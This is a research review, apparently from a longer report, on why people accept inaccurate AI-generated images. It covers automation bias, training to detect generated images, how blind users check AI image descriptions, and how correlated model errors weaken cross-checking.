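*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) studied people who looked for visible faults with an AI's help. Wrong AI output sometimes made their performance worse, but the researchers found little sign of overreliance. They suggest this may be because the AI was unreliable, which gives people a reason to keep checking. If so, better image generators could increase overreliance, since users who rarely see an obvious mistake have less reason to look for a subtle one.

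### When accepting an unchecked picture makes sense

Automation bias and knowledge neglect are failures of thinking, but a person may also sensibly decide not to check an image, because checking takes time and many images don't matter much.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a strategic choice. People weigh, though not necessarily consciously, the effort of doing or checking a task against the benefit of getting it right. They would therefore rely on the AI less when checking takes less effort or a right answer becomes more valuable.

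A simplified version of this idea fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that the picture is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the loss from using a wrong picture and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a teacher thinks that 30% of AI-generated pictures of an unfamiliar subject are wrong, and that putting a wrong one on a worksheet would be as bad as wasting an hour. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the picture is wrong, studying it for two minutes has perhaps a 5% chance of revealing the error. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.9 minutes, which is less than the two minutes spent. Looking up photographs takes ten minutes but has a 70% chance of revealing an error, so its expected benefit is 12.6 minutes and it is just worth doing. If the picture looks so convincing that the teacher puts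 the chance of an error at 10%, the expected benefit of looking up photographs falls to 4.2 minutes, less than the ten it takes, and the teacher will reasonably skip it.

The other causes affect the teacher's estimate of *p*. People who see nothing wrong tend to lower their estimate, although an outsider's failure to spot an error is almost no evidence that the image is correct, as the earlier worked example showed. The image's polish and trust in the machine may lower the estimate further. The decision not to check can therefore be sensible given what the person believes, even when that belief is much too optimistic.

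The person who decides whether to check an image also doesn't always bear the loss, *L*, from an error. The teacher would spend ten minutes of the evening checking, but the class learns the wrong thing if an error gets through. For a birthday card, *L* is close to zero whoever bears it.

#### Cheaper checks in a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance by how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions.

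| What the researchers changed | What happened to overreliance |
|---|---|
| A medium maze instead of an easy one, with only the AI's answer | It rose |
| The AI's route highlighted on the maze | It fell in hard mazes but not in easy or medium ones |
| The route written out as "left, up, right" instead of highlighted | It was higher than with highlighting, and no lower than with no route at all |
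| The route coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall | It fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version |
| A bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | It fell |

The written and highlighted routes gave the same information, so the difference between them must come from how easily people could use it. People can see at once that a highlighted line running through a wall is wrong, but they have to trace written directions step by step, and many apparently didn't bother. The result for the blue route suggests that people don't stick with an answer they can plainly see is wrong, although the group was tiny.

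Anyone with enough patience can check a maze, because all the information is on the page, but patience is not enough to check a picture of an unfamiliar place. To find out how a Ghanaian dumpling should look, an outsider needs a trustworthy photograph or a person who knows, and they may not realise that they need either.

This difference may also explain why money worked in the mazes but not in the emissions experiment, where the chance of a bonus had no meaningful effect. People can solve a maze by trying harder, but they can't work out accounting rules they don't know that way. A simpler explanation is that Beck and colleagues offered only 75 pence, and only to the most accurate 10% of participants, while the maze experiment paid for every correct answer. Another is that many of the emissions checkers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

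The emissions experiment did find an effect from the effort of correcting a suggestion. Half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they marked slightly fewer as wrong than the others did. They let more errors pass but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Rejecting a picture takes similar effort, because the user has to work out what to ask for instead.

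### How to tell bias from ignorance

A person may accept a wrong picture because they trust the machine too much or because they know nothing about the subject, and their behavior looks the same in both cases. To separate the two, researchers could show the same wrong picture to three groups. They would tell one group that an AI made it, tell another that a human illustrator drew it, and tell the third nothing about its source. Everyone would mark the errors they see and then take a short quiz on the facts involved.

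| If people accept the picture mainly because of | Effect of the AI label | People who pass the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Little or none | Find most of the errors |
| Automation bias | More people accept it | Miss errors that they find when the label names an illustrator |
| Gist perception or knowledge neglect | Little or none | Miss errors under every label, but find them when asked about that detail |

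The AI label needs to be compared with an illustrator label because people may defer to any named source. If both labels make people more accepting than no label does, the cause is respect for authorship in general and has little to do with automation. The AI label could also make people less accepting, since many have heard that generators make mistakes.

Like the familiarity experiment proposed earlier, this one would need accurate pictures as well as wrong ones. The researchers should also tell participants that pictures from each source are equally accurate, because trusting an illustrator more isn't a bias if illustrators make fewer mistakes.

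Labels work for people who come across a finished picture, but someone who types a prompt already knows that a machine will make the picture. To study these users, researchers could play the part of the AI, as Beck and colleagues did. Participants would write a request to either "an image generator" or "an illustrator" and get the same picture either way, from a set prepared in advance.

Such a study would need about 350 people per label for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if each person judged one wrong picture and the AI label raised acceptance from 60% to 70%. Researchers could use fewer people by having each person judge many pictures, or by asking people to describe the subject before they see any picture, much as Rosbach and colleagues collected each pathologist's own estimate first. A person who writes that a Kasavu saree is plain off-white cotton with a gold border,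 and then accepts a heavily embroidered one from the "generator", gives much better evidence of automation bias than someone who accepts it having never heard of the garment.

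## Does experience with AI help people who lack knowledge of the subject?

Experience with AI probably gives only a little help to people who don't know the subject. People who watch a tool fail become more cautious about it, and a short course can make people better at telling generated images from photographs. But someone who has never seen banku, a Ghanaian dish, won't learn what it looks like from either. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether experience with AI helps people catch false content in subjects they don't know, so any answer rests partly on inference.

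### What people do after watching a tool fail

Anthis and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data, to test how errors affect reliance. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool that draws simple diagrams of linked boxes, like those in project plans. Each participant watched ten attempts. Before each result, they saw a sketch of the diagram a hypothetical user wanted and the user's prompt, and guessed whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the group. Half the groups saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half on the most complex.

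Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. Each new task paid 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. They entered the most they would pay for a try, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. Otherwise, they paid nothing and got no try.

Under this procedure, known as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, people do best by bidding what a try is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time should value a try at 30 cents. If they bid 40 cents, they may have to pay 35, and if they bid 20, they may miss the chance to buy a try for 25. A bid is therefore a better measure of reliance than a survey question about trust, which people can answer carelessly without losing money.

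The mean bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to put people off more, because a tool that fails at simple things is hard to predict. An exploratory analysis did find an effect among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, who bid about 9 cents less after five easy errors than people who follow the subject every day or week. Perhaps people who follow AI already expect it to make silly mistakes.

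Bids fell by less than the errors seemed to justify. A participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the ten attempts, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Overreliance isn't the only possible explanation, because ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write their own prompts, which they may have doubted they could do well. Participants also didn't trust the tool blindly, since those who had watched it succeed nine times out of ten bid as if it would work for them only slightly more than half the time.

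All of these errors were easy to see because participants could compare each diagram with the sketch. Before bidding, they also saw a summary that included the percentage of errors. A person who generates a picture of an unfamiliar festival has no sketch to compare it with, and nobody tells them the error rate. If they can't see the errors, a generator that gets half of its festivals wrong looks the same to them as one that gets them all right, so they would have no reason to rely on it less. This is an inference, because the diagram experiment had no group that went without feedback.

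### When nobody points out the mistakes

Experiments with text advice support the inference. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers counted how often students gave in.

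| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who learned the right answer each time | Students who got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% gave in | 90% gave in |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students found an adviser with a perfect record and one that had been wrong four times in a row equally persuasive. The two columns come from separate experiments, but a third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback, found the same pattern. Students' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

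What the students knew made a difference even without feedback. The first conversation was about a question that the student had answered with great confidence. When the adviser disagreed with the student, it won 84% of these arguments if it was defending the truth and 57% if it was defending a falsehood. In the fifth conversation, which was about a question the student had been unsure of, it did no better with the truth than with a falsehood. An outsider looking at a generated image is in much the same position as a student in the fifth conversation. (A picture doesn't argue back, so the percentages themselves won't carry over to images.)

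People who get no feedback still use other clues to judge who is reliable. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people who never learned whether their advisers were right reported more trust in those who agreed with them more often. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on reported trust, although it had some effect on how much the advice changed people's confidence. If people treat image generators the same way, they will trust a generator that draws what they already imagine. The heritage workshop participant who expected a cyberpunk Hong Kong and got one would then trust the generator more because the image matched that expectation.

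A user could get real feedback by asking the generator for something they know well, such as a hospital ward for a nurse or a drum kit for a drummer. But the result may mislead them about how well it draws other subjects. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone in Paris who tests a generator on Parisian streets will probably get good pictures, because people photograph Paris constantly, and may then trust its pictures of a village in Ghana too much. Someone in Kerala who tests it on a snake boat may get a bad picture and become too suspicious of its pictures of dogs.

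Noticing an image generator's errors can help users estimate how often it is wrong about similar subjects. That estimate helps them decide when to look something up, but it doesn't help them find an error by looking at the picture.

### Can people learn to spot AI-generated images?

Most training in this area teaches people to judge whether an image is AI-generated or real. Practice alone seems to help little. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort deliberately difficult images, 20 per session. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and those who tried again improved only slightly.

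Teaching people what to look for works better. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session with an expert and then judged 40 more. The session covered all five categories of flaw, from extra fingers to the wrong uniform, using 50 generated images and seven real ones. Half of the analysts saw one set before the training and the other set after it, and the rest saw them in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained judgements of the same images.

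Training raised the analysts' accuracy at telling real photographs from generated images by 9 percentage points, from 72% to 81%. Because there were only 32 analysts, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Most of the gain came from analysts calling fewer real photographs fake. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14 points, while the 4-point rise on generated images was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the improvement lasted.

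Before the training, the analysts did about as well as the public had done on the larger collection from which these images came. Familiarity with generative AI made little difference to these scores. Analysts who used it often got 72% right and those who rarely used it got 68%, a gap that means little with about ten people in each group. The gap was larger for experience in digital forensics, which includes checking whether images are authentic. Analysts with some experience got about 74% right, and those with none got 63%. Experience of checking images may therefore matter more than experience of using AI, although these groups were just as small.

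Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in a much larger experiment. They recruited 1,200 US adults, gave each one lesson or none, and asked them to judge ten generated images and five real ones. They repeated the procedure with 600 people in a second study. The table gives the share of generated images that each group recognised.

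| Lesson | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 68% |
| Written tips on common flaws | 69% | 80% |
| The same tips with example images | 74% | 81% |
| A game of finding the flaw | 66% (not significant) | 78% |
| Ten practice images with the answers | 60% (not significant) | 69% (not significant) |
| An explanation of how generators work | 64% (not significant) | 72% (not significant) |

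Two weeks later, the benefits in the first study were no longer statistically significant. In the second study, only the group that had seen tips with examples still did significantly better than the untrained group (78% versus 69%).

Geissler and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that their lessons did not make people more suspicious of real photographs. Their statistical tests were mostly inconclusive, which is different from finding no effect. In the first study, people who saw tips with examples recognised 80% of the real photographs, compared with 84% for people who had no lesson. In the second, people who played the game recognised 75%, compared with 83%.

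The weak result for explaining how generators work is notable because "AI literacy" often means this kind of knowledge. But the explanation was only one paragraph long, and the experiment tested whether people could spot fakes. Someone who understands that a generator fills in whatever a prompt leaves out might be more willing to look up those details. The experiment couldn't detect this benefit because it didn't ask participants whether the content was accurate.

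### Does looking for artefacts help with false content?

Training people to judge an image's origin probably helps them catch some false content. An analyst who knows how a stethoscope works and has learned to inspect objects, shadows and lettering will notice when one in an image couldn't work. After the training session, one analyst wrote that chair seats don't usually levitate. Everybody knows this, so the training may only have reminded people to use what they knew.

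Experience with AI is much less useful to people who lack knowledge of the subject. Geissler and colleagues warned participants that fake images may "violate subtle rules specific to different cultures" or be historically inaccurate. Their example was the well-known fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which most American adults can recognise as unlikely. The warning might prompt someone who knows that Bangladesh's main language is Bengali to check the lettering in a picture of Language Day, but an outsider would have nothing to check it against.

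Training might even increase overreliance. People who have learned to look for waxy skin and merged fingers may trust a picture that has neither. If they don't know where it came from, they may conclude that it is a photograph of something that really existed. The person who wrote the prompt knows that it isn't a photograph, but may still take the lack of visible flaws as a sign that the generator worked well.

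The more often artefacts and false content occur together, the more reassuring a clean picture should be. This overlap may have been more common in older models. In the audit of DALL-E 3's heart pictures that Wang, Song and colleagues describe, raters found incorrect text in 85% of cases and many anatomical errors. If many of those labels were visibly garbled, a student who had learned to check lettering would have had good reason to distrust the anatomy too.

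Other medical pictures lack these warning signs. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, images from DALL-E, DeepSeek, Gemini and Midjourney scored about as well as the control images for detail and clarity, but all four generators scored significantly worse for anatomical accuracy.

Some invented numbers show how the value of a clean picture can disappear. Suppose half of all pictures of some subject have false content. An older generator leaves artefacts in 60% of the pictures with false content and 20% of the accurate ones. Among its pictures without artefacts, the share with false content is

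(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%.

A newer generator gets the content wrong just as often but leaves artefacts in only 10% of the pictures with false content and 5% of the accurate ones. Now the share is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 49%.

With the older generator, finding no artefacts cut the risk of false content from 50% to 33%. With the newer one, it cuts the risk by about one percentage point. A user who learned to trust clean pictures a few years ago could be following a rule that no longer works. (Newer generators probably make fewer content errors as well, but that is a reason to trust all of their pictures more, whether or not anyone has inspected them for artefacts.)

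It is unclear whether people are reassured in this way, and some evidence points towards suspicion instead. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70% of a group that had judged everyday scenes said they lean towards "AI-generated" when they can't decide whether an image is real, as did 89% of a group that had judged more specialised scenes. Visitors to the website run by Kamali and colleagues also began by calling 63% of images fake, although this bias shrank after a few images. But these people knew they were taking a test that included fakes, whereas someone making a worksheet isn't looking for them. Suspicion about an image's origin may also have no effect on whether people believe what it shows.

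A simple, direct test would be to show trained and untrained people generated images with no visible artefacts, some accurate and some with false content, and ask them to mark anything wrong with what the images show. If training reassures people, the trained group should accept more of the false content. The test should include both people who know the subject and people who don't, since training could help one group and mislead the other.

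### What knowledge of the subject adds

Histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, is a good field for testing the effect of subject knowledge, because biomedical students have seen many histological images and most people have never seen one. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, recruited undergraduates at German universities. Of the 816 who completed the survey, 526 had worked with histological images and 290 had never seen one. Each student saw eight real images of mouse kidney tissue and eight generated ones, and judged which were real.

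Students with experience classified 69.3% of the images correctly, compared with 54.5% for students without it. Guessing would give 50%, so the inexperienced students did little better than chance. The experienced students also took slightly longer over each image, which Hartung and colleagues interpret as a more active search based on their training.

The students called experts in the paper's title were undergraduates with modest experience, and the researchers expect that a pathologist would do better. Students were not randomly assigned to study biology, so some of the gap could come from differences between people who choose these courses and those who don't. The 15-point gap is still larger than the average gain from the analysts' training, though the images and people were too different for a strict comparison.

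Ten of the experienced students and none of the inexperienced students classified all 16 images correctly, but most of the experienced students made several mistakes. The researchers had adapted Stable Diffusion to kidney tissue using either three real images or 15. Both groups of students found images from the three-image version easier to classify than real tissue, and images from the 15-image version harder. Fifteen images is very few for AI training, but it was enough to fool many people who had studied the subject.

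Senior specialists also often fail to recognise images from current generators. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists with four to 20 years of experience on 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 generated by GPT-Image-2 and a Gemini image model. They recognised 45% of the generated X-rays. The figure was 56% when the model had worked from a written description alone and 34% when it was also given a real X-ray of a healthy person to alter.

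The radiologists tended to trust the X-rays. Four-fifths of the X-rays were generated, but the radiologists labelled only about 38% as generated, and they mislabelled just 8% of the real ones. Nobody had told them how many were generated, and each X-ray came with a plausible clinical finding, such as a measurement of the heart's width. They may reasonably have assumed that an X-ray with no obvious fault was real. Training people to spot artefacts might encourage the same assumption in others.

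These results measure whether experts can tell generated images from real ones, not how much false content they miss. A generated image of a kidney or chest can be anatomically correct, and an expert who mistakes such an image for a real one learns nothing false about anatomy. In the medical audits described earlier, specialists judged the content itself and rejected many of the images. If a student asks for an X-ray showing pneumonia in the lower right lung, a radiologist who can't tell that the result is fake may still see that the pneumonia is missing. The student might not know where to look, even after extensive training on AI images.

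## How do blind users judge generated images they cannot see?

Blind people judge generated images through descriptions, often written by another AI model. They can catch a mistake when two descriptions conflict, or when a description contradicts something they know. They have little chance of catching one that every description leaves out or gets wrong in the same way. Of the main studies, only the one on a tool called GenAssist used generated images, while the others used photographs, 3D models or text. Most of them also included people with low vision.

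### Knowing the subject without seeing the picture

A blind creator may know a picture's subject better than a sighted outsider does, but be unable to see whether the picture is right. For example, someone who reads braille every day knows what a valid braille cell is but can't feel the dots in a picture on a screen, so they have to ask a person or an AI model whether the dots are right.

An AI model's check of a generated image may be wrong too. In the audit by Johnson and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted so much invalid braille that at most 15% of the images it accepted could have been correct. A blind braille reader who relied on GPT-4o would have kept many images that a sighted braille reader would have rejected.

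Blind users also have difficulty telling whether the generator or the describing model made a mistake, since both can be wrong. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people about apps that describe photographs. One of them, a Khmer speaker, had a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, and an app described the dancer as an animal. The participant knew the app was wrong because none of their shirts had an animal on it. If they had asked an image generator for an Apsara and the app had described an animal, they couldn't have known whether the generator had drawn an animal or the app had misread the dancer's crown.

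In the earlier worked example, a sighted expert noticed 80% of the errors in details they knew about, and 38% of the pictures that looked fine to them were faultless. Suppose the expert is blind, and the description leaves out most details, revealing only a quarter of those errors (also an invented number). Then only about 8% of the pictures that seem fine to the expert are faultless, close to the outsider's 5%. The expert can make up for this by asking questions. If the answers raise the share of revealed errors to 80%, the figure returns to 38%. An outsider can ask as many questions but may not recognise a wrong answer.

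### How GenAssist describes a picture

*GenAssist* (Huh, Peng and Pavel, 2023) starts with a study of eight blind creators using an image generator for the first time. They asked the researchers 89 questions about the results. Of these, 51 were about whether an image followed the prompt, and 34 were about how images compared. The creators soon noticed that the generator was adding details the prompt hadn't mentioned. One pointed out that the women in every image wore office clothes.

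GenAssist automates this questioning. Suppose a blogger enters the prompt "a young chef is cooking dinner for his parents" into the image generator Midjourney and gets four candidate images.

1. The language model GPT-4 turns the prompt into questions, such as "How old is the young chef?" and "Are the parents present in the image?"
2. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, answers each one for all four images.
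3. GPT-4 summarises the answers. Here, the fourth image shows a young man instead of a child, and the second has no parents in it.
4. A second set of questions covers what the prompt left open, such as the setting, objects, lighting and colours, and asks about visible flaws.
5. GPT-4 combines everything into a description of each image and a comparison of all four.

The blogger reads the results in tables that work with a screen reader, software that reads a screen aloud. They can also type their own question and get an answer for every image.

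Huh and colleagues checked GenAssist's tables for 80 Midjourney images.

| What the tables reported | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Setting | 97.5% |
| Whether the image followed the prompt | 92.8% |
| Objects | 82.9% |
| Perspective, such as a close-up | 71.8% |
| Flaws, such as badly drawn hands | 60% (3 of 5) |

GenAssist reported flaws in only five of the 80 images, while a human describer wrote that all four images in one set had some error in the fingers or clothing. A blind user who heard "None" under flaws therefore learned very little about whether the image had any.

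#### What creators could do with it

Twelve blind creators tried both GenAssist and a simpler tool that gave short captions, a list of objects and a box for questions. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), they rated GenAssist 1.5 and the simpler tool 3.6 for understanding the differences between ready-made images. They were also happier with the images they generated themselves when they used GenAssist. Five revised their prompts with GenAssist, and none did with the simpler tool.

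One creator wanted an image of a distracted woman in a kitchen where "the food is smoking". GenAssist's comparison of the generated images mentioned women smoking cigarettes. This let her verify the images against her intention without a sighted helper, and she reworded the prompt.

Some creators also caught GenAssist's mistakes, because its tables overlap. One part described a woman as walking down a street, while another answered "Yes" to "Is she dancing?" From the conflict, creators could tell that something was wrong but not which answer was right. They did not notice mistakes that conflicted with nothing else in the tables. For example, GenAssist described one woman as happy when her expression was neutral, and the creator, who wanted her to look stressed, rejected the image for that reason.

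#### What it could not guarantee

GenAssist mainly checks whether a picture matches the prompt, but a picture can match the prompt and still be false. For "a woman in a Kasavu saree", it might generate the question "Is the woman wearing a Kasavu saree?" The answer depends on whether BLIP-2 can recognize one. A creator from Kerala could do better by asking about the border and the fabric, but people rarely asked their own questions once they had GenAssist's tables. When judging ready-made images, all 12 did so with the simpler tool and only one with GenAssist. This saves effort, as Huh and colleagues say, but asking questions is also how creators could apply what they know about the subject.

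Creators rated the tool as useful, but the study did not measure whether the images they chose were accurate.

GenAssist's parts are also old. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer models, which handle both text and images, very rarely describe things that aren't there, unlike the captioning models before them. A GenAssist built today would probably make fewer mistakes. Another approach is to give the user less to check. *AltCanvas* (2024) presents an editor in which blind people build a picture piece by piece, so they already know roughly what is where, though each piece can still contain a knowledge-dependent error.

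### Touching, phoning and asking a friend

Blind people had worked out ways to check AI descriptions long before researchers built tools for it. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed tested apps on things they already knew. One tried an app in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Others checked by touch. When an app suggested that a package was ice pops, its owner could feel that it was corn on the cob. Another had an app read out the extension number of their office phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor.

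Blind users can't check a generated image by touch or sound, because there is no physical object to feel or hear. They can only compare results from different apps, ask sighted people or rely on what they already know.

Comparing apps often doesn't settle which description is right. When one participant photographed a room, one app reported a clock and another a hat, and the participant couldn't tell which was correct, or whether either was. Background knowledge can also mislead users. A teacher doubted an app that reported a vending machine in the staff room because they had never come across one in a staff room, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

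Sighted people can settle many of these questions, but blind users may hesitate to ask them. One creator in Huh and colleagues' first study asked only a handful of people for help because he feared others would think he wasn't independent. A sighted friend may also know nothing about the subject. For example, a friend who has never seen an Apsara can't confirm that a picture shows one, only that it looks like a dancer.

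#### How many errors slip through

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an experiment in which blind participants used an app to identify common food items, such as cans and bags of chips. They recognised only half of the app's errors, even after repeated attempts. This gives a rough idea of how well blind users judge generated images. The participants had real objects to work with, so people judging an image may well do worse.

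The best evidence on everyday use comes from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 blind and low-vision people used a GPT-4o app 551 times over two weeks in late 2024. The app first described their photograph in one sentence, and about 92% of these descriptions contained nothing false. Users could then ask questions, and the app got 22% of the 549 answerable from the photograph wrong or partly wrong. For questions about text and graphics, it got 35% wrong or partly wrong, with errors as small as giving 100 mg instead of 200 mg for a medicine label.

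This gap is a problem for knowledgeable creators, whose best way to check an image is to ask about specific details. The first description is more reliable, but it is only one sentence long and is unlikely to mention a detail such as the stern of a boat.

Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came when they could check an answer immediately. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app wrongly answered that it didn't. He learned of the error because a friend was nearby. Without the friend, he would presumably have recorded the answer as satisfactory in his diary.

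### When descriptions disagree

Checking several apps by hand is slow, so *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a system that automates it. The system has three AI models each describe the same image three times. It merges the nine descriptions into one that keeps the variations, as in "a small side table or a nightstand", and summarises where the models agree, where they disagree and what only some mention.

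Fifteen blind people each judged descriptions of nine images chosen because they were hard to describe, including blurry photographs, a map and a chart. The study was not about generated images. For each image, participants got a single description, a plain list of all nine descriptions, or a version that merged the nine and included a summary. They had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable, meaning false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

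| | One description | List of nine | Merged, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| False or speculative claims correctly reported, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly reported, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |

People reported almost five times as many claims with the merged version as with a single description. Their reports of false or speculative claims were also more often correct, at about 88% compared with 78%.

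The fivefold figure still overstates the system's benefit. Nine descriptions contain more false statements than one, so there were more errors to find, and the study counts the errors people found but doesn't report what share of all errors that was. The fall in perceived reliability is also hard to interpret. Scepticism was the right response to these images, but the study had no easy ones to show whether people would stay confident when the descriptions were reliable.

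People who got only one description had to judge it by its style. They complained mostly about missing detail, and sometimes about hedging phrases such as "it appears to be". One participant thought the description of a chart was very reliable because it "sounded more factual", although it was one of the descriptions with the most factual errors. A confident tone may reassure listeners much as a polished image may reassure viewers.

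People who got several descriptions looked for inconsistencies between them, and these accounted for about 95% of the claims they reported. This sometimes misled them. One participant rejected a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

### Why agreement proves less

If people find errors by looking for disagreement, they will miss the errors that all the models share. Such errors are common, at least in text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

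Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence when their errors overlap. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better model errs only where the other does, this happens 5% of the time, ten times as often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which gives this example, also found that pairing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted the same false claim.

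Disagreement between answers is still a useful warning. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a system in which several models, trained for the task, vote on which passages in an AI's answer about an image are false. The system came first in three of the four languages in a competition, and its models tended to disagree where human annotators did. A user who hears two different answers should therefore look further, though hearing the same answer twice is weaker evidence that it is correct than it may seem.

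Even when models agree on what a generated image shows and are right, the image may depict its subject inaccurately. For example, nine models may all correctly report a long boat full of rowers in matching dress, but the picture may not show what a Chundan Vallam really looks like.

### True descriptions can leave people with the wrong idea

A description can also mislead without containing any errors. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper et al., 2026) tested this with 3D models, such as a dragon, a skull and the US Supreme Court building. Ten blind and low-vision people asked questions about the models and used clay to build what they understood. Sighted researchers played an AI assistant, reading from scripts they had checked for accuracy. If the script had no answer, they said so.

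When the participants then described a change they would make to the model, many discovered how much they didn't know about it. One wanted to add claws to the dragon but wasn't sure whether it already had them. Kim and colleagues call this the "use-to-editing gap", because a general impression is enough to recognise an object but not to change it.

They distinguish four ways in which a description can fail:

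- It says something false.
- It leaves out something that matters.
- It puts a fact in terms that the listener can't translate into a shape.
- It contains the fact, but the listener never asks the question that would bring it out.

A sighted person who checks the description for accuracy will catch the false statement but may miss the other three. Participants found the missing questions especially hard. Some worked around this by suggesting a detail themselves and asking whether it was right. One, for example, asked if a tail was attached to the back of an animal.

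Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and one of the researchers scored the clay models on the same scale. Two people rated their confidence 7 for both of their models, and all four models scored 1. This is weak evidence of severe overconfidence, because clay is a poor test of understanding for anyone who isn't used to sculpting, and only one person did the scoring. Kim and colleagues draw no conclusions from the confidence ratings.

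Blind users may interpret omissions from a description differently when the image is generated. The person with the dragon assumed it had no claws because nobody mentioned any. A creator who knows snake boats well may instead assume that an unmentioned stern has the right shape, because every real one does.

### What carries over to sighted outsiders

Of the problems blind users face, not knowing what to ask carries over most directly to sighted users. An outsider who sees a generated picture of people boating at a gurdwara has all the visual information but still won't think to ask whether anyone boats there. Agreement is probably weak evidence for sighted users too, because four matching pictures from one generator tend to share their errors, and an AI model asked to check a picture may share them as well.

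Blind users have the advantage of knowing that they can't see the picture, whereas an outsider who has looked at it may feel that they have checked it. Many blind users have used description apps for years and expect mistakes. One advised beginners, "Don't rely on them. Find their strengths and weaknesses." However, the studies recruited mostly experienced users, so they may overstate how careful blind people are in general.

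Sighted outsiders have their own advantage, because they can compare a generated picture directly with a real photograph. A blind user needs descriptions of both, and either description may leave out the detail that differs. Models that describe images better should therefore help blind experts a great deal, but they will help sighted outsiders less, because outsiders can already see what the picture shows.

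A blind expert and a sighted outsider might check an image quite well together, with the expert naming the details that matter and the outsider reporting what is there. Johnson and colleagues came close to testing this. A second researcher scored images using only the written criteria and mostly agreed with the researcher who had led the workshops, except on guide canes.

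## What happens after a wrong image is accepted?

People who accept a wrong image may believe what it shows, remember it later and pass it on. Experiments support the first two effects, although only some used AI-made images. The evidence on spread comes mostly from public cases, which show that it can happen but not how often.

### Realistic pictures and false headlines

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) report the most direct experiment with generated images in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. They took 20 photo-like Midjourney pictures from a Reddit forum and wrote a false news headline to fit each one. They also paired 20 true headlines with real photographs. The stories were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange events.

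The 212 participants, all US residents, first rated how realistic each picture looked on a scale from 0 to 10. Then they saw its headline and rated how much evidence the picture provided for it. In a second round, they rated how much they believed each headline.

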